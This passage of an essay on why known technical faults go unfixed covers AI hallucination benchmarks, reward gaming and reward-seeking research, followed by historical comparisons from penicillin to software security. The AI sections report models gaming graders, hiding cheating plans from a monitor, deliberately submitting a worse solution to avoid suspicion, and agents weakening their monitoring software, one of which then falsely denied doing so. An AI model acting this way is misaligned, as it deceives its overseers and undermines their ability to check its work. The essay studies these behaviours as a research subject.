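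Their remedy is a separate program, called a Licensing Oracle, that checks each factual claim against a structured store of knowledge and blocks any that fail. In their experiments it stopped every false answer. But somebody has to build the store first, and many customers use a language model precisely for questions that no database covers. The design resembles the database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe, so the two sides agree that a system with an outside check can avoid hallucinating.

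They disagree about whether a transformer can learn when to abstain without one, and the evidence favours Kalai and colleagues. Their paper reproduces OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities closely matched its success rate after the first stage of training, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The network therefore had usable information about its own reliability, and later training made that information less accurate. And gpt-5-thinking-mini did decline half the questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to abstain as one more pattern of words, but a customer who wants fewer false answers has no reason to care how the model does it.

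They have a stronger case about guarantees, because a model that has learned when to hold back an answer will still sometimes misjudge, and no scoring rule can rule that out. Incentives seem to explain much of the hallucination rate, and the architecture helps explain why it doesn't reach zero.

### A benchmark that subtracts wrong answers

In November 2025, two months after the OpenAI paper, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis put the idea into practice. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced a benchmark of 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, from taxation to programming libraries. The company objected that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives laboratories an incentive to make their models attempt every question.

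*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports a net score and a hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts 1 point, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly, gets 30% wrong and declines 30% has a net score of 10 and a hallucination rate of 50%.

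In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39% against Claude's 36%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

| When | Best net score | Model | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | 4.8 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Original set |
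| April 2026 | 33 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original set |
| September 2026 | 44 | GPT-6 Astra | Original set |
| November 2026 | 54 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Harder set |

The harder set, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so the last step in the table probably understates the improvement.

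OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, complicates this. It had the highest accuracy recorded on the benchmark, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, not among all its answers, so when GPT-5.5 didn't know, it usually answered anyway. It failed to get 43% of the questions right and answered 86% of those wrongly, which is 37% of all questions. Subtracting that from 57% gives its net score of 20.

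Seven months after OpenAI's researchers had described the fault and its cause, the company released GPT-5.5, a flagship model that guessed more freely than its rivals' best models. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50%. GPT-5.5 had gained 14 points over the previous version, mostly by answering more questions correctly. Even OpenAI, which had identified the fault, had not fixed it, at least in that product. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table. It was not among the three most accurate entries that Artificial Analysis listed, the lowest of which scored 65%, so its hallucination rate can't have been much above 60%.

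### What the benchmark can take credit for

It would be convenient to conclude that a better scoring rule fixed the fault. The scores do not show that, partly because a model can raise its net score just by learning more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has the results for the harder set, gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%. With a net score of 54, that implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% right and about 31% wrong a year earlier. If it had known as much as Gemini 4 Carbon but guessed as freely as before, it would have scored about 39. If it had learned nothing new but guessed as rarely as Gemini, it would have scored about 29. Both changes mattered, then, and the larger one was knowledge, which developers would have pursued anyway. (The two models faced different questions, so these figures are rough.)

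The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the benchmark led developers to work on hallucination. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, mainly through accuracy, when the benchmark was still new, so Google could hardly have built the model in response to it. Claude 4.5 Haiku already had a hallucination rate of 26% at launch, so Anthropic had presumably been working on the problem before anybody ranked models by it. Customers were also complaining throughout, and there was no comparison group of developers without the benchmark.

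The argument for giving AA-Omniscience some credit is that its scoring now counts in a ranking that companies care about. The Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, did not include AA-Omniscience among its ten tests in late 2025. It now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A model that knows 60% of the answers and declines the rest gets 6 points for accuracy and the full 5 for never hallucinating. If it guesses the rest and is right a tenth of the time, its accuracy rises to 64% but its hallucination rate becomes 100%, so it gets 6.4 points and 0. Guessing therefore lowers its total by 4.6 points, which is enough to matter when models are closely ranked. Another test in the index, worth 10%, still counts only right answers, although the model is asked to state how confident it is.

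There is also little sign that developers trained their models on the benchmark itself. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones. A hallucination rate taken alone is easier to manipulate, because a small model that declines almost every question will do well on it while being of little use. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

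Hallucination is a fairly encouraging case. The fault annoyed customers, somebody found a way to score it, and the best results improved a great deal in a year. The scoring worked because each question has a known answer, so a program can distinguish "I don't know" from a made-up answer.

### Reward gaming becomes a product fault

Guessing for marks is a mild form of reward gaming, in which a model earns a high training or test score without doing what its developers meant the score to measure. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues, listed it as one of five practical problems and called it reward hacking. One of the paper's examples was a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, and so switches off its camera. Later that year, OpenAI described a program trained to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting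 targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets, which scored more than finishing the race.

This remained a laboratory curiosity for most of the next decade. It became a commercial problem when developers began training language models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that software can score. Code that passes a set of tests earns a reward, and it can pass because it works or because the model has altered the tests. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. On one task, which called for a faster program, o3 found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that.

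Companies responded quickly to problems that customers could see. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it advertised that they were 65% less likely than the previous model to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks prone to them. A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users excessively and they objected. The company traced the fault partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had in effect rewarded flattery.

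These repairs came about nine years after the 2016 paper, but a serious attempt to reduce the fault came only months after it appeared in products. The pattern was similar for running costs.

### Faults that customers can't see

Suppose a coding assistant fakes success on 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and customers catch 8 of the 10. One way of retraining it reduces the faking to 4 tasks, of which customers still catch 80%, or about 3. Another leaves the faking at 10 tasks but makes it harder to spot, so customers catch only 2. A developer that judges by complaints will prefer the second, although it leaves two and a half times as much faking. This can happen without anyone intending it, if the developer keeps whichever version draws fewer complaints.

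In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described an experiment with a model that often wrote out its plan before cheating on programming tasks. They used a second model to read these plans and penalise the first model for them. The first model still cheated in many cases but stopped writing down its plans to do so.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studies reward-seeking, a model's tendency to work out what its grader will reward and do that. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, usually a program. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Training on more examples doesn't help, since both models earn the full reward.

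To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. A capable model might have disbelieved the same claim in a prompt, or suspected a test. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

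| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before it read any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as the copy in the 87% cell, so it was already behaving as if finishing was what counted. On 14 programming tests with harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users or developers. Their behaviour changed much less when the disagreement did not involve the grader.

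The experiment shows that a late version could have passed an honesty test because it inferred that honesty was being graded. It doesn't show how much reward-seeking remains in a released model after safety training, since it tested unfinished versions that OpenAI did not sell, and the size of the effect varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

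A company that removed this tendency would have little evidence of the improvement to show customers. The repaired model would behave just like the old one on ordinary tasks, where somebody checks the result. It would do better only on tasks that nobody checks, so a buyer could not tell which model was worth more. The company could therefore capture little of the repair's value, even when the total value is large.

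### Why more training may spread it

A trait can become more common during training even though no reward refers to it. The mathematics comes from the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a population's average trait into how strongly the trait goes along with success and how much it changes as it passes from one generation to the next. In reinforcement learning, success is the reward. If answers in which the model thinks about its grader earn slightly more on average than other answers, training will make such thinking more frequent.

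*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. The researchers tracked features, which are patterns of activity inside the network, and froze the layers that produce them, so the second part of the equation was zero. Over 20 steps of training, the equation accurately predicted how much the features changed. The experiment was small and the features were harmless, but the result supports using the same mathematics for traits that matter more.

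In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published "Toward a Science of RL Dynamics". Its framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. With 1,000 training attempts at one task, a trick that suits that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task's own trick can earn a reward only 10 times, while working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward in all 1,000 attempts.

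This is awkward for developers because varied training also makes a model useful for many kinds of work. They have a strong, immediate commercial reason to broaden training, but doing so may create an unwanted tendency that customers will not notice for some time.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable. The model may still take the shortcut, but it doesn't learn that it gets rewarded for going against its instructions, and it is less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues note that this works only partially.

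### Two readings of the same record

Optimists can point out that developers are also spending money on the hidden part of the problem. OpenAI helped pay for research showing that its own training made a model more attentive to the grader than to OpenAI. It has also published cases of misbehaviour that outsiders might never have found. Fortune counted 19 such cases by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. Later that month, ABC News reported two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested the agents might just have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

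Developers also use their own models, and a company that relies on them for research loses money when a model fakes a result, even if nobody outside the company hears of it. Hidden faults also become visible once somebody invents a way to measure them. Reward-seeking might then get a public score and steadily decline, as hallucination did.

A public score for reward-seeking, however, would be much harder to keep reliable. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised the choice between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user because they expected graders to reward that. A list of published incidents also doesn't show how many went unnoticed. A company could estimate the number by having two teams search the same records separately. If each team found 20 cases and only 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 80. But the estimate would be too low if both teams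 were likely to miss the best-hidden cases, which matter most here.

Greenblatt predicted that such cheating would persist mainly where checking is very difficult, which places him between the optimists and the pessimists. Christiano is far more worried. In November 2026, ten years after he helped to name the problem, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

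The experiments with o3 fall well short of supporting that forecast. Breaking a promise to finish a programming task does not show that a model is planning to seize anything, and no study of incentives could confirm the guess of three years. Still, Christiano's worry does point to a weakness in the optimists' argument. Aircraft makers could learn from the Comet's crashes, but a developer has no similar failures to study if its model behaves well whenever it expects a check. If the first failure everyone can see is catastrophic, customers' complaints will come too late to prompt a repair.

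## Penicillin, antibiotics, longitude and software security as comparisons

Machine learning is too young to show what happens to a problem over a century, and governments have seldom deliberately changed the rewards for working on it. Older fields offer examples of both. In the histories of penicillin, antibiotics, longitude and software security, people knew about a problem or its remedy for years before anyone put serious effort into it. Each history is useful for examining who could have profited from acting sooner and what finally brought the effort.

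### Penicillin

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at a London hospital, returned from holiday to find mould on one of his dishes and no bacteria around it. He published the finding the next year. The active substance, penicillin, was so unstable that neither his assistants nor other chemists could purify it, and for a decade bacteriologists used crude mould juice mainly to separate one microbe from another. Drug companies showed little interest. *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (Costello, 1966) cites a survey of letters from 1933 to 1940 in which research laboratories, but not drug manufacturers, asked for samples of Fleming's mould.

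Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began serious work on penicillin in 1939. They grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns, extracted the drug, and showed in 1940 that it protected mice from a deadly infection. Their first patient, a policeman with an infected scratch, improved remarkably in February 1941 but died after the supply ran out. Charities, the university and a public research council paid for the English work, which Costello estimates cost about $100,000 in all.

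The Oxford team had a new technique for removing impurities, so the chance of success (*p* in the earlier formula) had risen along with the number of people trying. The small team needed only about two years, which makes the problem look more neglected than hard, but it was somewhat harder for the chemists who had tried earlier without the technique.

Making penicillin in quantity was a separate problem. British companies were busy with the war, so in the summer of 1941 Florey went to the United States, where a few companies were interested but none would commit. One reason, according to Gross and Sampat (2022) in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, was that penicillin was already a known molecule, so a company could patent only a way of making it and would have to share the market with anyone who found another way.

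That October, the Committee on Medical Research, which organised American wartime medical research, began urging these companies to work on penicillin. It brought them together, passed results between them, arranged antitrust waivers and ran trials of what they produced. Meanwhile, a government farm laboratory in Illinois had found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, raised the mould's penicillin output tenfold. The laboratory's Robert Coghill reported this to the heads of four companies ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, George Merck, who had been pessimistic, replied that industry could produce the drug if his own laboratories confirmed the result.

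In 1943 the War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, took charge of increasing penicillin production. It looked at more than 175 companies, chose 21, and gave them priority for construction materials. It also shared technical knowledge, provided some money, and decided who received the penicillin. The table converts American output into numbers of patients, using a wartime estimate of one million units per patient.

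| Year | Output in billions of units | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | 6,800 | 6.8 million |
| 1949 | 133,229 | 133 million |

The price of 100,000 units of penicillin fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949, so the cost of one patient's supply fell from $200 to under $1.

The committee spent only $21 million, or roughly $400 million in 2024 dollars, on about 570 contracts covering every kind of medical problem (Gross and Sampat 2025, *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*). That total excludes what companies and other agencies spent on penicillin factories. Gross and Sampat call the committee's wartime record mixed. The committee tested more than 14,000 compounds in search of a replacement for the malaria drug quinine and struggled to find one, though it did show that soldiers could safely take an existing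 drug. Much of the benefit came later, as research on the subjects the committee had supported grew quickly into the 1960s.

The committee also failed to make penicillin synthetically, and Costello blames patents for the time companies spent trying. Companies could not patent natural penicillin but could hope to patent a synthetic version, so they focused their research there and guarded the results. In mid-1943 the committee was still struggling to make them share, and it succeeded only through contracts that gave the government the final say over patents based on shared information. Gross and Sampat instead explain the focus on synthesis by the committee's own expectation that it would be quicker. Either way, companies may have been slow to build fermentation plants because a synthetic drug would have made the plants worthless.

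The war changed so many things at once that it is hard to say which one led companies to put more effort into penicillin. They gained a guaranteed buyer, access to scarce steel, permission to cooperate and a patriotic motive, all within two years of a tenfold improvement in yield funded by a public laboratory. Merck and Pfizer had started looking into penicillin before Florey arrived, so they might have produced it in peacetime, though surely more slowly.

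After the war, competition drove the price of penicillin down. Costello notes that Merck, Lederle and Parke Davis, which had done badly in the penicillin market, then brought out new antibiotics that they could sell under patent. He takes this as a sign that competition pushed companies to innovate, and for a while new antibiotics arrived quickly.

### Antibiotics kept in reserve

Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that bacteria could become resistant to penicillin, so people have known about this problem for about as long as the drug has been on general sale. Drug-resistant infections now directly kill more than a million people each year, and resistance contributes to over four million deaths, according to Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026*, which reports on a review of 25 drug companies.

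Few new antibacterial drugs are being developed. The World Health Organization's *Antimicrobial resistance* page lists 90 antibacterial agents in clinical trials in 2025, down from 97 in 2023. Only 15 of the 90 are innovative, and only five work against at least one of the bacteria that WHO considers most dangerous. Regulators have approved 17 new agents against WHO's priority bacteria since July 2017, but only two of the agents belong to a new chemical class.

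Doctors are right to keep a good new antibiotic in reserve, because bacteria become resistant to it faster the more people use it. But hospitals pay by the dose. Suppose a company spends $500 million developing an antibiotic, and hospitals buy 2,000 courses a year at $5,000 each. The company takes in $10 million a year, so it would need 50 years to recover the $500 million even if the drug cost nothing to make. The drug is valuable mostly because it's available if older ones fail, and the company can't charge for that. It could earn more by persuading doctors to use the drug freely, but then bacteria would become resistant and the drug would stop working.

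Achaogen, a small Californian company, won American approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Large companies have been leaving the field, and Express Pharma reports that the antimicrobial pipelines of the large research companies shrank by 35% over five years. WHO counts 232 preclinical programmes, but 90% of the companies involved have fewer than 50 employees. Grants and charities fund much of this early work. Such funding, known as a push incentive, helps small companies bring a drug to market, but they then face the same lack of sales that bankrupted Achaogen.

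Some antibiotic withdrawals are less alarming than they sound. In the United States, Merck has stopped selling Recarbrio, an antibiotic that regulators there approved in 2019. *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre in Minnesota, quotes one physician who says that the drug hardly differed from several others and "was never going to be used". Another expects doctors to miss it mainly for one kind of hard-to-treat infection. A funder who counts new antibiotics without asking what each one adds could end up paying for drugs like this.

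In July 2022 Britain's health service signed contracts to pay for the availability of two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. The fee was fixed at £10 million a year for each drug, however many doses doctors prescribed. According to *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*, by NICE, the public body that assesses drugs' value to the health service, the fee depends mainly on that assessment. The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, called the model world-leading in *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025).

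Its effect on research is still unknown. Both drugs existed before the pilot began, so the pilot could show only that a government and a company can agree on a fee. Britain also makes up only about 3% of the world economy, which is too little to change a global company's plans. If every country paid in proportion, a £10 million fee would grow to around £330 million a year, but most countries do not pay this way.

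The wider scheme has been slow. The health service invited bids in August 2024, and NHS England planned to start contracts on 1 April 2026. In June 2026, a minister told Parliament that a panel was assessing each product, according to the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026).

On 25 November 2026 the European Union adopted two pull incentives. One lets member states join a subscription scheme. The other gives the developer of a priority antibiotic a voucher that extends market protection for a different medicine. *Jak Unia Europejska chce walczyć z brakiem nowych antybiotyków* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) describes a draft under which a voucher would last one year, its owner could sell it, and the EU would issue at most five in 15 years. A voucher could not extend protection for a medicine with European sales above €490 million in each of the previous four years.

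A voucher needs no government budget, but health insurers pay for it by waiting another year for cheap copies of some other drug. If that drug has sales of €400 million a year and copies would have halved the bill, the voucher costs insurers €200 million. That cost depends on which drug is chosen, not on how good the antibiotic is. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* welcomes both measures but warns that their effect will depend largely on design and funding.

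### A promise to buy vaccines

The best-known purchase guarantee in medicine was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The bacterium killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in countries too poor to pay what a vaccine company would normally charge. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the guarantee, which was called an advance market commitment. Companies that joined would receive a subsidy of $3.50 a dose on their early sales, on top of a price of up to $3.50. In return, they had to keep supplying poor countries at that price, without the subsidy, for years afterwards.

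Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who had helped develop the idea, reviewed the results in 2020. Companies had produced three suitable vaccines, and poor countries had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Poor countries also caught up with the rest of the world in using the vaccine several years faster than they did with rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

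Critics such as the sociologist Donald Light objected that the first two vaccines, from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, were close to completion before the donors signed any agreement. The companies had developed them largely for rich countries, where an earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. On this view, much of the money rewarded work the companies would have done anyway. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, also argued that the price was too high.

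Knowing what the money was for narrows the disagreement. Kremer and his co-authors distinguish technologically distant products, where a commitment has to encourage research, from close ones, where it mainly has to encourage companies to build enough factories. They class the pneumococcal vaccine as close, so the commitment is little evidence of whether a promise to buy can bring about an invention. It may have increased manufacturing capacity, but the comparison with the rotavirus vaccine does not isolate its effect, because the two vaccines also differed in other ways.

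The programme could have been worthwhile even if the critics were mostly right. If the commitment saved all 700,000 lives, the $1.5 billion subsidy cost about $2,100 per life. If it saved only a fifth of them, the subsidy cost about $10,700 per life, which is still cheap by the standards of rich countries' health services. Neither figure includes the ordinary price of the vaccine.

The donors could make their promise because they could specify the product. They listed the strains that a vaccine had to cover, and regulators knew how to test one. A government that wanted to buy a fix for prompt injection could perhaps do something similar and have attackers test each entry. A specification for an AI system that behaves well when nobody is checking would be much harder to write.

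### The longitude prize

A sailor can find latitude from the height of the sun at noon, but longitude is harder because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour. To work out how far east or west of home the ship is, the sailor needs to know both the local time and the time at home.

Both practical ways of finding longitude at sea relied on knowing the time at the home port, and both were old ideas. Johannes Werner proposed using the moon's position among the stars in 1514, and Gemma Frisius proposed carrying a clock in 1530. Spain and the Netherlands offered rewards for a solution around 1600. Shipowners and navies would have gained from one, but an astronomer who published better tables of the moon could not have charged every ship that used them.

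In 1714, seven years after a British fleet struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly and lost well over a thousand men, Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The full sum required a method accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. A clock could therefore gain or lose no more than two minutes in about six weeks, or under three seconds a day, on a rolling ship that passed from cold to tropical heat. Astronomers needed similar precision to find longitude from the moon. It moves against the stars by only about half a degree an hour, so an error of one sixtieth of a degree in its position puts the ship's longitude off by nearly half a degree.

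The prize was slow to attract anyone able to win it. The commissioners in charge held their first recorded meeting in 1737, after 23 years of mostly hopeless proposals. They met to consider a sea clock by John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, and gave him £500 to build a better one. They made more payments later, so the prize became a source of grants as well as a reward for results.

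Harrison finished his fourth timekeeper, a large watch, in 1759. His son took it to Jamaica in 1761, and the Harrisons calculated that it was only five seconds out on arrival. The commissioners objected that the Harrisons had corrected for a steady daily error they had not declared beforehand, and that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to judge the result. On a second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, the watch was about 39 seconds out after nearly seven weeks, which is a sixth of a degree of longitude, or a third of the error the rules allowed.

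The commissioners still did not pay in full. The original law required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and they doubted that a single watch, which had taken years to make, met this requirement. In 1765 Parliament offered Harrison half the money for explaining his design and the other half once other people could copy the watch. One of the judges, Nevil Maskelyne, was also the leading advocate of the lunar method. He tested the watch at Greenwich and reported that it was unreliable. Harrison appealed to the king, and in 1773, when he was 80, Parliament voted him a further £8,750. He received about £23,000 over his lifetime, but the commissioners never formally awarded him the prize.

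Dava Sobel's popular history *Longitude* (1995) tells this as a story of jealous astronomers cheating a genius. Later historians, including Richard Dunn and Rebekah Higgitt, have been kinder to the commissioners. The navy needed hundreds of timekeepers, and one that worked twice did not prove that anyone could supply that many. A London watchmaker's copy went with Captain Cook in 1772 and performed very well, but it cost about £500. Maskelyne published tables for the lunar method from 1766, and many sailors relied on them for decades because they were far cheaper than a watch.

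Parliament set a precise target for accuracy and a vague one for usefulness, and the vague one caused nearly all the trouble. Delay made the prize worth much less to an inventor, just as it reduces the value of the reward for companies running slow cancer trials. At an interest rate of 5%, the £10,000 that Harrison received in 1765 and the £8,750 he received in 1773 would together have been worth less than £3,000 to him in 1730, when he began. By contrast, Netflix's scoring left little to dispute, and the company paid its prize within months of a team reaching the target.

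The lunar method also shows why a prize should not specify which technology to use. The commissioners paid for work on both clocks and the lunar method, including £3,000 to the widow of Tobias Mayer, whose tables of the moon Maskelyne used. If Parliament had offered the money only for astronomy, as many experts would have advised in 1714, Harrison might never have worked on clocks for use at sea.

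### Software security

A buffer overflow is a common software flaw in which a program accepts more data than fits in the memory set aside for it and writes the excess over whatever is stored next to that space. An attacker who chooses the extra data carefully can take control of the machine. A study for the US Air Force described the danger in 1972. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm used such a flaw to spread across the early internet, and in 2001 the Code Red worm used another to infect hundreds of thousands of computers running Microsoft software.

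That year Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in "Why Information Security Is Hard" that such problems persist largely because the people able to fix a system are often not the ones who suffer when it fails. His best example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund it unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud, because they had reason to spend the money where it worked.

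Anderson gave two further reasons for software companies in particular. In a market where customers want whatever everyone else uses, the first product to become popular may keep its lead for years, so a company does better to release early and fix problems later. Buyers also can't tell whether software is secure, and they won't pay extra for a claim they can't check. Users had little reason to help either, since an infected home computer often attacked somebody else.

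Defenders are also at a disadvantage. If a program has a million flaws and the company finds 10,000 of them, an attacker who finds one at random has a 99% chance of having found one the company missed.

Several changes have since brought more effort, and they worked in different ways.

After the computer worms of 2001, big customers, including the US Air Force, complained to Microsoft. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features, and Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its developers and search for flaws. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard of Microsoft later reported that Windows Server 2003 had about 60% fewer serious security bulletins than Windows 2000 over a similar period. These are the company's own figures, and the number of bulletins also depends on how hard outsiders looked for flaws.

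Researchers who find a security flaw in software can tell the company privately or publish it. A 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues found that publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Publication also tells attackers about the flaw, so many researchers now give the company a deadline to fix the flaw before they publish it. Google's Project Zero usually allows 90 days. It reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

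Some companies pay bounties to outsiders who report security flaws in their software. Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner found in 2013 that Google had paid about $580,000 over three years for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Flaws reported for bounties made up roughly a quarter of those that each company fixed and announced. Each programme cost about as much as employing one extra security researcher.

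There is less evidence on liability, because software licences have usually denied responsibility for losses. American states began requiring companies to tell people when thieves had taken their data, which makes a breach more embarrassing and expensive. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. A 2024 European directive extends product liability to software, but only for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

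Most of these measures sped up the repair of individual flaws but did much less about the underlying cause, which is that popular programming languages let a program write outside its allotted memory. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the flaws it repaired each year were still memory errors of this general kind. Languages that prevent such errors had existed for decades, but they made programs slower, and nobody wanted to rewrite old code. Newer languages, such as Rust, avoid most of that slowdown. Google wrote more of its new Android code in memory-safe languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The effort to remove the cause thus came about half a century after it was identified, once a technical advance had made the better fix practical.

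### How far the comparisons carry

A reader could cite penicillin to argue for government direction, the vaccine commitment to argue for a promise to buy, and software security to argue for publicity. Like the machine learning histories, these are a biased sample of famous cases, so they don't prove a general rule.

AI also changes much faster than the institutions in these histories. The British health service signed its first antibiotic contracts in 2022 and was still assessing products for the next round four years later. AI companies replace their main models several times a year, so a government that took that long to design a reward might be paying to fix a fault in models that nobody used any more. Delay matters less for a fault such as vulnerability to adversarial examples, which has persisted through every generation of models so far.

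Another difference is that only a few companies train the most capable models. That should make them easier to organise, as the penicillin committee found when it began with four firms. A company that finds a fix benefiting the whole market also captures more of the gain, about a third if three companies share the market equally, compared with a twentieth if 20 do. But a customer with only three suppliers has less power to demand a fix than the US Air Force would have had with 20. An outsider like Harrison may also be unable to test a good idea on a large model without a company's permission.

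A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer in a day, whereas a drug company needs new trials and a shipowner had to buy a watch. Quick changes make fixes easier to adopt, but they also strengthen the temptation Anderson described to release early and repair later. Companies lack this control over models that anyone can download, because users can keep running the old version. A programmer who finds a buffer overflow can usually fix it by changing a few lines of code, while a fault in a neural network may be spread across billions of weights.

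## What happened when AI made effort on mathematical problems cheap

It is hard to tell from the histories of penicillin and longitude how much of the delay came from difficulty and how much from neglect. Mathematics recently came closer to an experiment, because attempts became easier to make while the problems stayed the same. In early 2025, a serious attempt at an open problem usually took an expert weeks or months. By late 2026, an AI model could make one for a few hundred dollars.

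The best records concern questions asked by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. He posed thousands of them in papers and letters, often offering his own money for a solution. They range from problems central to number theory or combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, to little more than asides.

### Bloom's list

In early 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began a public list of Erdős's problems, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. Erdős had written over 1,000 papers, and nobody had collected all his questions in one place, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each question that Erdős had left vague. He hoped modern methods would clear up the obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones.

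From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 open problems on the list were marked as solved, though in some cases someone had only just found or checked a solution that was years old. The rewards had not risen, and AI was still little use for research mathematics, but anyone with some free time could now find a problem, read a clear statement of it and see what was known. One of the most active contributors, Wouter van Doorn, had a day job in customer service support. In November 2025 he posted progress on one problem and successfully defended it against an objection from Terence Tao of UCLA, perhaps the best-known living mathematician.

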